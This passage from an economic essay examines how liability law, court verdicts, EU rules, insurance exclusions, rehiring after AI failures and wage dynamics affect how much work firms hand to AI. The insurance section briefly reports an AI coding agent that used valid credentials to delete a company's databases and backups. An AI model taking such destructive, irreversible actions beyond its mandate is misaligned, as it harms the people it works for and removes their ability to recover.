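Once the AI makes fewer errors than the person, liability costs favour using the AI. With an AI error rate of 0.5% and a loss of $10,000, the person's expected cost is $120 and the AI's is $51, and the gap widens as the loss grows. Courts could add to the pressure to use AI. In *T.J. Hooper* (1932), a US appeals court held tugboat owners liable for cargo lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios to receive weather warnings, even though few owners supplied them at the time. A hospital that refused to use a more accurate AI system might lose a lawsuit on similar grounds.

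Liability of this kind slows delegation but does not create a balancing loop. If a firm doubles its delegation, its expected damages and its savings both double, so it faces the same tradeoff on the next task.

### When someone else bears the loss

The $950 figure assumes that the firm pays for every error in full. But many victims never sue or cannot prove what went wrong. If the firm pays only a fifth of the losses, whoever caused them, L\* rises fivefold to $4,750.

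A disclaimer of the same size has a larger effect if it covers only the AI's errors. Suppose a firm's terms of service halve what it owes for its AI's errors but not for its staff's. The AI's 3% error rate then costs the firm as much as a 1.5% rate would without the disclaimer, and L\* rises to $3,800. If the disclaimer removed two-thirds of the loss, the AI's errors would cost the firm no more than the person's, and no loss would be large enough to save the person's job. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan already leaves its clients to bear the losses an AI agent causes.

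Bankruptcy limits what a firm can lose. Suppose checking a building's design costs $20,000 with an engineer and $1,000 with AI, at the same error rates as before. L\* is then $950,000. A firm with $500,000 in assets can lose no more than that, so avoiding the AI's extra errors is worth at most $10,000 to it (2% of $500,000), less than the $19,000 it saves by using AI. It would choose the AI even if a collapse could kill a hundred people. Liability is therefore weakest for firms with few assets, which could end up taking the riskiest work.

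### What courts have made companies pay

In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about fares after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim a bereavement discount afterwards, which the airline's policy did not allow. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot told him. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

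The tribunal's decisions do not bind other courts, but the ruling became a standard warning to companies with chatbots. That warning has limits, because at the costs in the example, an airline that expected to pay the same C$812 for every error would still choose the chatbot.

California legislators have since barred a similar defence. From January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

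Other claims are far larger. According to AI Central's *The coverage gap*, Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company, is suing Google for more than $110 million. The company says Google's AI-written search summaries falsely reported that the state attorney general was suing it. It says it lost $25 million in sales in 2024 as customers cancelled.

The best-known verdict is against Tesla. In April 2019, a driver in Florida was using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, when he bent down to pick up his phone. The car ran a red light and a stop sign at about 100 km/h and hit a parked car, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant. These figures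 come from 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), which relays a report by the electric-car site Electrek.

Tesla appealed, and in November 2026 it was still urging the appeals court to vacate the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026). The victims' side replies that Tesla misled the driver about Autopilot's safety (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to reverse the verdict, or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about $172 million.

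Even the full $243 million is small beside Tesla's sales, at roughly $150 for each of the about 1.6 million cars it delivered in 2025. A steady run of such verdicts could change how Tesla designs or markets its software, but one is unlikely to stop it selling the system. The verdict also came slowly, more than six years after the crash. A Florida state senator proposed a bill to limit the liability of companies that make such systems. It stalled in committee in March 2026, but he can file it again.

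### Europe's new rules for defective products

The European Union has made it easier to sue over some AI errors. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A victim must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court may accept that a defect, or its role in the damage, was likely. Courts may also order companies to disclose evidence.

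The directive removes one of the ways firms raise L\*, because companies cannot limit their liability to victims by contract and national law cannot cap it. Bankruptcy can still limit what a company pays. Member states may set up schemes to compensate victims of insolvent companies, but these would not make a nearly bankrupt firm more careful.

The directive makes the manufacturer liable, but a different firm often decides whether to replace its staff with the product. If the manufacturer added the expected damages for each use to the price, the employer would face the same L\* as if it paid the damages itself. If the manufacturer charged everyone the same price, however, a firm using the AI for risky work would pay no more than one using it to sort letters, and would have less reason to keep its staff.

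The larger gap is the directive's narrow definition of damage. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Discrimination, breaches of privacy and purely financial losses do not trigger liability on their own. A patient injured by a defective diagnostic system could therefore claim under the directive, but a passenger in Moffatt's position or someone whom an AI system unfairly refused a loan could not, although national law might help them. As a result, the directive raises the cost of errors by cars, machines and medical devices much more than the cost of errors in office work.

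Countries have also made uneven progress in adopting the directive. Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) reports that, about two months before the deadline, only Hungary and Croatia had finished writing it into national law. Another 12 countries had started, and the remaining 13 had reported no significant progress.

A second law would have helped with claims outside the directive. The AI liability directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have let courts presume a causal link in some cases where a company had been at fault. The Commission formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025, according to Ganado Advocates' *The EU's Approach To AI Liability* (2026). In Jahangir's *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (2026), Brando Benifei, an Italian Socialist, discusses the gaps the withdrawal left. Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament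 demanded new liability rules in October 2026, but centre-right members replied that the AI Act was enough, according to Stanciuc's *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (2026).

### Strict liability after the midterms

After Democrats won Congress in November 2026, the AI policy newsletter Transformer argued that lawmakers might now consider strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for AI developers, according to International Business Times. Lawmakers had proposed two related bills before the election. A bill from senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls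 out AI liability proposal*, 2026). In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several kinds of AI law but considers their scope and timing uncertain under divided government.

National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products* describes a state bill that would make chatbot providers liable for any injury to a user, even if they took all reasonable care. The bill's definition of a provider could include a shop with a customer-service chatbot on its website. One committee approved the bill on 19 October 2026, but neither house had passed it.

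State governments can also sue under existing laws. On 14 October, eight attorneys general filed coordinated suits accusing OpenAI of deceptively marketing its products as safe, as Zweifel-Keegan describes in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*. If they win, OpenAI may have to change its products or advertising, but a firm that replaced its call centre with ChatGPT would owe nothing for doing so.

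### Insurers begin to exclude AI

Most firms buy liability insurance, which changes what an error costs them. Until recently, most policies did not mention AI, so they might cover its errors by default. National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight* calls this "silent AI" coverage. Such coverage gave firms a reason to delegate work to AI. If a policy pays 90% of every loss and the premium does not depend on the firm's use of AI, L\* in the example rises from $950 to $9,500.

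Insurers are now withdrawing that cover. In January 2026, ISO, which drafts standard policy wording for much of the US market, introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, according to a description from Verisk, ISO's parent company, relayed in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). Some insurers have gone further with their own wording. W. R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central.

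An exclusion that applies only to AI more than cancels the hidden subsidy. The firm still pays a tenth of the loss when a person makes an error but pays all of it when the AI does, so L\* falls to about $655, lower than with no insurance. Unlike ordinary damages, such an exclusion can protect human work even when the AI is as accurate as the person, because the firm would still keep the person wherever an error cost more than about $2,100.

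It is not yet clear how many firms face this choice. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that Berkley, Chubb, Travelers, Berkshire Hathaway and AIG had each filed by April to use the ISO forms or their own equivalents. Rosanes also cites a review that found 2,369 exclusion records in 49 states by mid-year. These records are filings with state regulators. They permit an insurer to use an exclusion but don't show how many customers have one. Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) found in April that ordinary policies still covered many AI losses.

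An exclusion also cannot influence a firm that has not noticed it. Lucas wrote in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (November 2026) that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most clients had not checked their cover. Erin Kenneally says something similar in Hinton's *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (2026), though she has a commercial interest in the problem because her company sells risk data to insurers. If she and Lucas are right, many firms will learn about the exclusion only when an insurer rejects their claim.

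### Does insurance slow AI or make it possible?

AI Central suggests that insurers could regulate AI faster than any government. They can change their terms each time a customer renews, without waiting for a legislature or a court. They also have a reason to worry about delegation as a whole. An Aon executive, Kevin Kalinich, told the Financial Times that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. What they cannot price is a fault in a widely used model that sets off thousands of claims at once. This worry could turn liability from a brake into a balancing loop:

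*delegation to the same few models → (+) risk of simultaneous losses → (+) cost of insurance → (−) delegation*

The opposing view is that many firms would not deploy AI without insurance, so insurance speeds delegation by limiting their losses. Certification helps by giving insurers and buyers evidence of how often a system fails. In 1894, American fire insurers backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical equipment. Its certificates helped make electricity acceptable in buildings that insurers had feared would burn down.

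A similar market is forming for AI. In 2025, the startup Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London that covers losses when an AI system performs worse than expected. Another startup, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits for AI agents. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) reports that leading cyber insurers now explicitly cover some AI losses, though a policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 on an AI claim. The article adds that cyber policies are usually written for attacks by an intruder. Such a policy might not have covered the losses in April 2026, when an AI coding agent with valid credentials deleted the databases and backups of the software company PocketOS in nine seconds.

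The history of cyber insurance supports the second view. Insurers removed many computer-related losses from general policies and sold separate cover for them, and companies kept using the internet. Jones Day sees insurers trying to do the same with AI. Exclusions may hold back some risky uses for a few years while insurers collect data. After that, an insurer should charge a firm less for an accurate AI system than for a less accurate employee.

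Liability itself has a similar effect. Business groups led by the US Chamber of Commerce argue that the Tesla verdict could stifle innovation (Kang, *Tesla's $243M Crash Verdict Can't Stand, Biz Groups Say*, 2026). An association of plaintiffs' lawyers replies that such damages encourage companies to make better, safer products (Curley, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*, 2026). Both groups have money at stake, and each could be right about a different period. If damages lead developers to reduce errors, L\* rises, and firms delegate work that they had kept for people. One stated aim of the EU directive is to "encourage the roll-out and uptake of such new technologies, including AI".

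The strongest reason to doubt that insurance will always help AI spread is that many losses could occur at once, and more data won't make those losses independent. But governments can step in when insurers won't cover a risk. When private insurers could not cover a major nuclear accident, Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which capped the industry's liability so that companies would build reactors. A similar cap for AI would weaken the balancing loop just as it began to slow AI's spread.

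### The moral crumple zone

A firm can have an AI system do the work and pay a person to check it. Suppose the AI costs $1 per task, and a review adds $5 and cuts the error rate from 3% to 1.5%. The review pays for itself when an error costs more than about $333. A firm worried about damages may therefore keep a few reviewers and dismiss the people who used to do the work.

If the reviewer catches nothing but courts make the reviewer pay half of the damages, the firm saves the same amount as before, so the review still pays for itself above $333. On cost alone, the firm has no reason to prefer a reviewer who prevents half the harm over one who only pays half the damages.

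The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this second role a moral crumple zone (*Moral Crumple Zones*, 2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest person takes the blame for a failure despite having had little control over the automated system, which protects the system and its makers. One of her examples is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447 into the Atlantic. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, stalled the aircraft. Elish argues that blaming the pilots hid how automation had left them unprepared to take over.

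A death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 followed a similar pattern. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed a pedestrian. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone. They also found that Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's own system was driving, and had not properly guarded against inattentive drivers.

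Employers usually have to pay for mistakes that their employees make at work, so blaming a clerk may protect a firm's reputation without reducing the damages it owes. Blaming a person saves more money when that person is outside the company that made the system, such as a driver or an independent doctor. In the Benavides case, the jury assigned the driver 67% of the responsibility. A fully driverless car would have no driver to share the responsibility, which gives the maker a reason to keep someone behind the wheel.

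Liability can therefore preserve jobs without preserving human influence. A radiologist who has to sign every AI report has some formal leverage, because the hospital cannot send out a report without a signature. But if she has to sign 400 reports in an eight-hour shift, she has just over a minute for each, and if the hospital penalises her for falling behind, she can rarely refuse to sign.

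## Companies that brought people back after AI failures

Employers who are unhappy with an AI system sometimes go further than adding a reviewer and give the work back to people. A reversal is the return of a role from a machine to a person because the machine did the job badly. It closes a short loop:

*delegation → (+) costly failures → (+) reversals → (−) delegation*

The loop is balancing, and it can work without legislators or courts because the firm itself bears at least some of the cost of the failures.

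Many of the reversals that newspapers describe do not return work from AI to people. A retailer that lays people off in a slump and hires again when sales recover never gave their work to a machine. A hospital that hires a radiologist to sign AI reports still uses the AI to read the scans. The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 also gave no role back to a person.

Layoffs that people link to AI are harder to classify. Commonwealth Bank announced about 120 job cuts in April 2026 while pushing to use more AI, but the staff union said automation had affected only six of the roles (The Business Times' *Australia’s biggest bank to cut 120 more jobs amid AI push*). In July the bank planned to cut another 176 technology jobs, and the union accused it of readvertising some of them in India, which the bank denied (Information Age's *Commonwealth Bank cuts more tech jobs*). If the bank had to refill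 jobs like these in Sydney, the reason might be that offshoring failed, not AI.

### Klarna's two freelancers

Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in instalments, is probably the best-known example, though it barely qualifies. In early 2024 it launched a customer service chatbot built on OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said in CBS News' *Klarna CEO says AI can do the job of 700 workers* that the chatbot handled two-thirds of customer chats. Klarna then needed a little over 2,000 agents on average instead of 3,000. The agents worked for outside suppliers, so Klarna laid off none of its own employees as a result.

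In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had led to "lower quality", and that customers should always be able to reach a person. Ivanova (2025) reports in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* that Klarna then had two new agents, both freelancers in a pilot scheme that let people choose their hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Klarna was otherwise still not replacing employees who left. Siemiatkowski had already told CBS News a year earlier that customers should have a human option.

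It is also unclear how badly the chatbot had failed. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested it, found that it recited company documents and quickly passed him to a person, but didn't make things up. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the consultancy Forrester, told CX Dive (2025) that customers had complained of generic answers and that the chatbot could not handle complicated questions. Klarna maintained that customer satisfaction had not dropped.

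Meanwhile, the chatbot took on more work. Klarna said the chatbot did the work of 700 full-time agents in 2024. The company raised that figure to 800 in May 2025, according to March (2025) in *Klarna Isn't Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*, and to 853 that November. CX Dive reports that Klarna's customer service and operations costs still rose over the year, from $42 million to $50 million a quarter. That is a 19% increase, but the number of active users grew by 32%, so the cost per user fell by about a tenth.

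The freelance scheme continued, and Siemiatkowski said customer satisfaction with its agents was "through the roof", according to CX Dive. He did not extend the idea to the rest of the company, and in Observer's *Klarna’s First Public Earnings Report* (2025) he says he does not believe hiring is the right approach for now. By February 2026 he expected Klarna's own staff to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, mainly by not replacing people who left (Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*). In November 2026, Klarna's *From returns to restaurant bookings* announced an assistant that shops, arranges returns and books babysitters, jobs customers used to do themselves.

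### Forty-five jobs at Commonwealth Bank

Commonwealth Bank's reversal was smaller but more complete. In July 2025 it cut 45 customer service roles after introducing an AI voice bot, which it said had reduced calls by 2,000 a week. The union said calls were increasing and the bank was asking staff to work overtime. On 21 August the bank reversed its decision. A spokesperson quoted in IBTimes UK's *AI Layoffs Backfire as 32% of Bosses Rehire Roles* admitted that its assessment had been wrong and "the roles were not redundant". The bank let the staff choose between keeping their jobs, moving elsewhere in the bank and leaving.

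The bank restored all 45 roles on their old terms. It blamed its own assessment rather than the bot, but if the union was right about the calls, the bot had not done enough of the work to replace anyone.

The bank also kept expanding its use of AI in online chat. It had launched a chatbot in late 2024, before the dispute over the 45 jobs, and by May 2026 the chatbot was resolving almost nine in ten conversations without an employee, according to Information Age's *AI drives fresh CommBank job cuts*. The article also cites a Bloomberg report that hundreds of people who answered the bank's chats for Nutun, an outsourcing company in Johannesburg, had lost their jobs. These workers were probably in a much worse position to challenge the bank's figures than the 45 Australians, who had a union that could do so.

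### McDonald's and Tesla

McDonald's began testing automated voice ordering at drive-throughs in 2021, using IBM technology, and expanded the test to more than 100 US restaurants. It ended the test in 2024. Ivanova mentions an attempt to add bacon to an ice cream order and another order that reached 260 Chicken McNuggets. Employees went back to taking the orders on ordinary terms, but there is no good count of the jobs involved. Staff had been there throughout and often had to step in, so they probably regained a task rather than jobs. McDonald's said at the time that voice ordering would be part of its future, and by 2025 it was planning AI drive-throughs again, this time with Google.

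Tesla's retreat in 2018 involved industrial robots and conveyors rather than the kind of AI that Klarna uses. The company had tried to automate much of the assembly of its Model 3 car, including moving parts around the factory. The robots handled soft or awkward parts badly, and the conveyor network worked so poorly that Tesla removed it. That April, chief executive Elon Musk wrote that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "humans are underrated".

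Tesla gave some of the work to people and in June opened a simpler assembly line in a large tent. Musk planned to hire about 400 people a week for several weeks for ordinary factory jobs. Many of them were for an extra shift, so it is unknown how many jobs returned because the robots fell short. Tesla later bought giant casting machines that make a single part to replace dozens of welded ones, and in 2021 it announced a humanoid robot for factory work.

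### How common are reversals?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often companies bring people back after AI failures. Boston 25 News' *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* says the frequency is hard to know, partly because companies that boasted to shareholders about cutting staff seldom publicise a change of mind. Most of the available numbers come from companies that sell staffing services, software or advice.

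The most widely quoted rehiring figure comes from Robert Half, a staffing firm that earns money when employers hire. It surveyed about 2,000 US hiring managers in 2026 and found that 32% had rehired for a role their organisation had cut because of AI. The figure is uncertain. TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* gives it as 29%, and press accounts disagree on whether the percentage refers to all the managers or only to those who had cut jobs. IBTimes UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* warns that it does not mean a third of all companies using AI have rehired. Managers who had rehired most often cited knowledge that the AI lacked (40%) and a greater need for human oversight than they had expected (38%). The second reason could easily describe hiring someone to review the AI's work rather than bringing back the old job.

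Other surveys had very different results. Careerminds, which helps laid-off workers find jobs, asked 600 human resources leaders at companies that had made AI-related layoffs. About two-thirds had brought back at least a quarter of the roles, according to IBTimes UK's *The Great AI Layoff Didn't Go As Planned*. Orgvue, which sells workforce planning software, found that 39% of business leaders had made staff redundant because of AI and that 55% of those thought it had been a mistake. That is about 21% of all the leaders, but those who regretted the layoffs did not necessarily rehire anyone.

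The number of AI layoffs is uncertain. The consultancy Gartner found in October 2025 that only 20% of 321 customer service leaders had reduced staff because of AI. In another Gartner survey, of executives at 350 large organisations, about 80% reported cuts as part of their AI plans. The two surveys asked different people about different things, but anyone calculating how often companies reverse these layoffs has to choose a starting number in that range. In a widely repeated forecast, Gartner predicts that half of the companies that cut customer service staff because of AI will refill the jobs by 2027.

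Employment records should be better evidence than managers' recollections. Visier, another software vendor, examined records for 2.4 million workers at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off employees later returned to the same employer. Jacobs reports in *New data shows companies are rehiring former employees as AI falls short* that this rate had been stable for several years but had recently begun to rise. Visier counted layoffs of every kind, though, so some of these people returned for reasons unrelated to AI. It also missed every role that employers filled with someone new. A better study would follow the roles, for example by checking whether firms that automated a job later advertised it again.

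Until someone does that, reversals look real but much less common than the headline surveys suggest.

### The gap between automating and returning

Part of the reason may be that returning to human workers costs more than keeping the AI. Suppose a firm saves $30,000 a year by giving a role to an AI system. It automates if it expects the AI's failures, including refunds, lost customers and any court damages, to cost less than that.

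To return the role, the firm would have to recruit and train someone. If that costs $30,000 and the firm spreads it over three years, it comes to $10,000 a year. The firm therefore brings a person back only if failures cost more than

*$30,000 + $10,000 = $40,000 a year*

Now suppose that failures cost $35,000. A firm that still employs a person will keep her, and an identical firm that has already automated will keep the AI. The second firm loses $5,000 a year compared with the first, but it would lose more by switching back, so it can keep using a disappointing AI system for years.

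Firms often end up in this position because they automate before they know what failures will cost. IBM, which sells AI services, surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 2025, and 64% said that fear of falling behind led them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the benefits. Only one in four of their AI projects had delivered the promised return. A firm that expected failures to cost $25,000 and finds that they cost $38,000 has made a mistake, but correcting it would not save money.

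The gap widens if the firm expects a new model to solve the problem within a year. It would then have only one year to recover the $30,000 it spends on rehiring, so it would bring people back only if failures cost more than $60,000 a year.

Real savings can be larger than in the example. Klarna reported in its IPO filing that its chatbot saved $39 million in 2024 by doing the work of more than 800 agents, according to The Information. That is at most about $49,000 per role, so with the same rehiring cost, failures would have to cost more than roughly $59,000 per role before Klarna gained by returning the work to people.

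A firm can narrow the gap by making it cheaper to rehire people. Commonwealth Bank reversed its cuts within weeks, so it probably had little recruiting or training to pay for. Klarna's freelancers may also require less commitment than permanent staff. If rehiring cost only $2,000 a year, the threshold for bringing people back would fall to $32,000. But workers who are that easy to rehire would be just as easy to drop when the chatbot improved.

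### Better AI weakens the loop

More delegation can strengthen this loop, because firms usually automate the easy tasks first and see more failures when they move on to harder ones. Improvements in AI weaken it. If failures cost the firm in the example $50,000 a year, it will bring a person back. If a better model then halves that cost to $25,000, the firm will automate the role again. The loop's goal is quality that the firm and its customers will accept, so it stops bringing people back once AI reaches that level.

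A customer who dislikes one bank's chatbot can move to another bank, but the threat of leaving is weaker if every bank has a similar chatbot. Firms would then have less reason to bring back human staff, even if the service stayed just as bad.

A restored job may also carry less authority than the old one. Someone who takes over when a chatbot fails can settle one customer's refund but may have no say over how the chatbot answers other customers. Forrester has predicted that many employers will move refilled jobs to lower-paid workers abroad, who may find it even harder to challenge the firm's decisions.

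In June 2026 the carmaker Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers over three years, after AI tools for quality control fell short. Ford has not said that it dismissed all of them because of AI, so this is not a simple reversal. But the engineers now investigate defects and teach younger colleagues, which gives them influence over how the company builds its cars. Ford also kept the AI tools and credits them with part of its improvement in quality.

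### Rare and costly cases

AI might keep failing in unusual cases long after it can reliably handle ordinary ones. IBM says its human resources assistant resolves 94% of routine queries, while the other 6%, including some that call for ethical judgement, still need a person. If each of those takes five times as long as an ordinary query, they make up about a quarter of the original work. If such failures persist, people would keep a role, and perhaps some leverage if the firm could not manage without them.

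But reversals may do little to protect that role, because firms learn slowly from rare failures. Suppose an AI system makes a $5 million mistake once in every 10,000 tasks, an average cost of $500 per task. A firm that gives it 1,000 tasks a year would wait ten years, on average, for the first mistake. Until then, the AI would seem to work perfectly, and the firm would have reason to dismiss the people who could prevent the mistake. Handing difficult cases to a person helps only if the AI can recognise which cases are difficult.

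People also learn to handle difficult cases by working on easy ones. IBM plans to triple its entry-level hiring in the United States in 2026, and its head of human resources, Nickle LaMoreaux, warns that without new recruits the supply of experienced staff "simply dries up" within a few years. A firm that stops training beginners could save money until its last experts retire, but if the AI then failed badly, $10,000 a year would no longer be enough to bring the work back.

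## Falling wages and new tasks

People whose work an AI system could do may be able to keep it by accepting lower pay. No legislator or judge has to act, and the AI doesn't have to fail, because the employer only compares two prices:

*delegation → (−) wages → (+) savings from delegating → (+) delegation*

If translation agencies hand half their work to AI, translators compete for the rest and their fees fall. An agency that still uses translators would then save less by switching to AI. This loop is balancing because it has one minus link. The Oxfordshire farmer who replaced ploughs with men using spades may have been an early case. The wage model in Kulveit and colleagues' account leaves this loop out.

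### Two directions for invention

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *The Race between Man and Machine*, treat the economy as a set of tasks. Inventors can automate a task that people do or create a new one that people do better than machines. For example, a bank might use software to add up its accounts, then hire analysts to compare forecasts that nobody previously had time to work out. On its own, automation reduces employment and the labour share and may reduce wages, while new tasks have the opposite effects.

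Inventors follow profits, and automation changes where the profits are. Once it has made labour cheap relative to what labour produces, there is less to gain from replacing people and more from finding new uses for them. This adds a second balancing loop, in which delegation means the share of all work that AI does:

*delegation → (−) wages → (−) new tasks for people → (−) delegation*

Wages don't have to fall in dollars for either loop to work. They only have to rise more slowly than productivity.

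In the model, machines end up doing every task if the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough relative to wages. Otherwise the two kinds of invention keep pace with each other, because automation makes labour cheaper, which discourages further automation. The model's long-run cost of capital depends largely on how willing people are to save, so it doesn't keep falling.

The model also assumes that people have the advantage in new tasks. That was a fairly safe assumption for machines built for one purpose, since a loom could not learn to design dresses. But a general AI system might learn a new job as quickly as a human recruit. In an MIT research brief with the same title, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) call the loop a powerful force but add that it is not guaranteed to be powerful enough.

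The record before modern AI is mixed. David Autor and colleagues estimate in *New Frontiers* (2024) that about 60% of Americans employed in 2018 had kinds of job that did not exist in 1940, so invention has created a great deal of work. But Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019) suggest that new tasks have stopped keeping pace with automation. From 1947 to 1987, automation reduced US demand for labour by about 0.48% a year and new tasks raised it by 0.47%. From 1987 to 2017, automation reduced it by 0.70% a year and new tasks raised it by only 0.35%. A strong balancing loop should have produced more new tasks as automation sped up, though the response may have been delayed by up to thirty years.

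### A $25 wage against a falling AI price

Suppose a clerk earns $25 an hour and an AI system costs $50 for the same amount of work. The employer keeps the clerk. If the AI's price fell to $20 and stayed there, a 20% pay cut would save her job, so the wage loop could offset a single price drop of that size.

Now suppose the AI's price falls to $10 after one year and $2 after two. To keep her job, the clerk would have to accept a 60% pay cut in the first year and a further 80% cut in the second. Once the AI is cheaper than she is, her pay has to fall as fast as its price. But her employer could not legally pay her less than the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. A minimum wage protects the income of people who keep their jobs, but it also stops the loop from lowering wages enough to preserve the other jobs.

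Even without a legal minimum wage, people need to earn enough to eat. Gregory Clark makes this point about horses in *A Farewell to Alms* (2007). The number of working horses in Britain fell from more than three million in 1901 to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark argues that there was always a wage at which all of them could have stayed in work, but that it would not have covered their feed.

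The prices AI companies charge for text have fallen faster than fivefold a year. Epoch AI's *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (2025) compared the cheapest models that could reach a given score on various tests. The price of the same performance fell between ninefold and 900-fold a year, depending on the test, with a median of 50-fold. Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that the price of matching GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, on a test of general knowledge fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, or roughly 19-fold a year.

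These studies measure the price of processing text, not the price of an hour's work. Newer systems often process far more text per task, and customers tend to want the latest model, whose price falls much less. Firms also pay people to check the output. If $40 of the original $50 was for computing and $10 for checking, and computing costs fell to a fifth each year, the total would be $18 after one year and $11.60 after two. The clerk could then keep her job by taking a 54% pay cut over the two years instead of a 92% cut.

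Some economic models assume a much slower decline. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (Chen, 2026) uses a continuous rate of 30% a year, citing industry estimates. At that rate, the AI would match the clerk's $25 in a little over two years and reach $2 in almost eleven. Wages, training and new tasks would have much longer to adjust. The strength of the wage loop therefore depends heavily on the price of a finished hour of AI work, which nobody has measured well.

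### When computing power is scarce

People may still have work even if an AI system is better than them at everything. Suppose an hour of computing can produce either $1,000 of drug research or $60 of bookkeeping, while a person can produce $30 of bookkeeping in an hour. Using that hour of computing for bookkeeping would give up $1,000 of research, so the computer's owner does better to hire the person. Economists call this comparative advantage, and use it to explain why a country can gain from importing goods that it could make more efficiently itself.

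In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin use a comparison between people and ants to discuss the argument that a far more capable AI might still trade with people, because its time would have other valuable uses.

The argument from comparative advantage depends on computing power being scarce. If it becomes so abundant that an extra hour costs only $20, the computer can do $60 worth of bookkeeping for that price. The bookkeeper does half as much in an hour, so nobody would pay her more than $10 for it. Comparative advantage can keep her employed, but it doesn't limit how far her pay can fall.

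### Work and wages after AGI

In *We Won’t be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out the consequences of this. He is one of the two economists who developed the 2018 model, and has sat on an economic advisory council at the AI company Anthropic since May 2025. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing power, and assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit.

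He divides work into bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which does not. Producing energy or food is bottleneck work. He tentatively lists crafts, hospitality, customer support and the work of judges as supplementary. In his model, AI eventually does all the bottleneck work, though people may continue to do some of it too.

Comparative advantage doesn't rule this out. People could specialise in some bottlenecks and AI in the rest, but the supply of human work is limited. Suppose people did all the wiring in new houses and AI did everything else. Unfinished houses would pile up and wiring would become extremely expensive. Using some computing power for wiring would then be profitable.

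In the extreme case of the wage loop, people could still find supplementary work. Restrepo argues that such work stays with people because so many are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using computers. In bottleneck work, people earn the value of the computing power they save. In both kinds of work, a wage cannot exceed the cost of the computing needed to replace the worker.

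Restrepo also finds that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If they were lower, a group of workers could do better by setting up a zone without AGI and producing what they used to produce. This result is about all workers combined, so some, like the clerk with the $2 wage, could still lose while others gained. It also concerns what wages can buy, and AI could make many goods cheaper. The argument assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. If the zone also needed land and energy, it would have to outbid the AGI economy for them. Restrepo thinks the resulting losses would be limited because AGI would help expand the supply of both.

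The labour share falls to zero even if wages hold up. In the simplest version of the model, where all work is bottleneck work, people's share of income is

*human work measured in computing power / (human work + machine computing power)*

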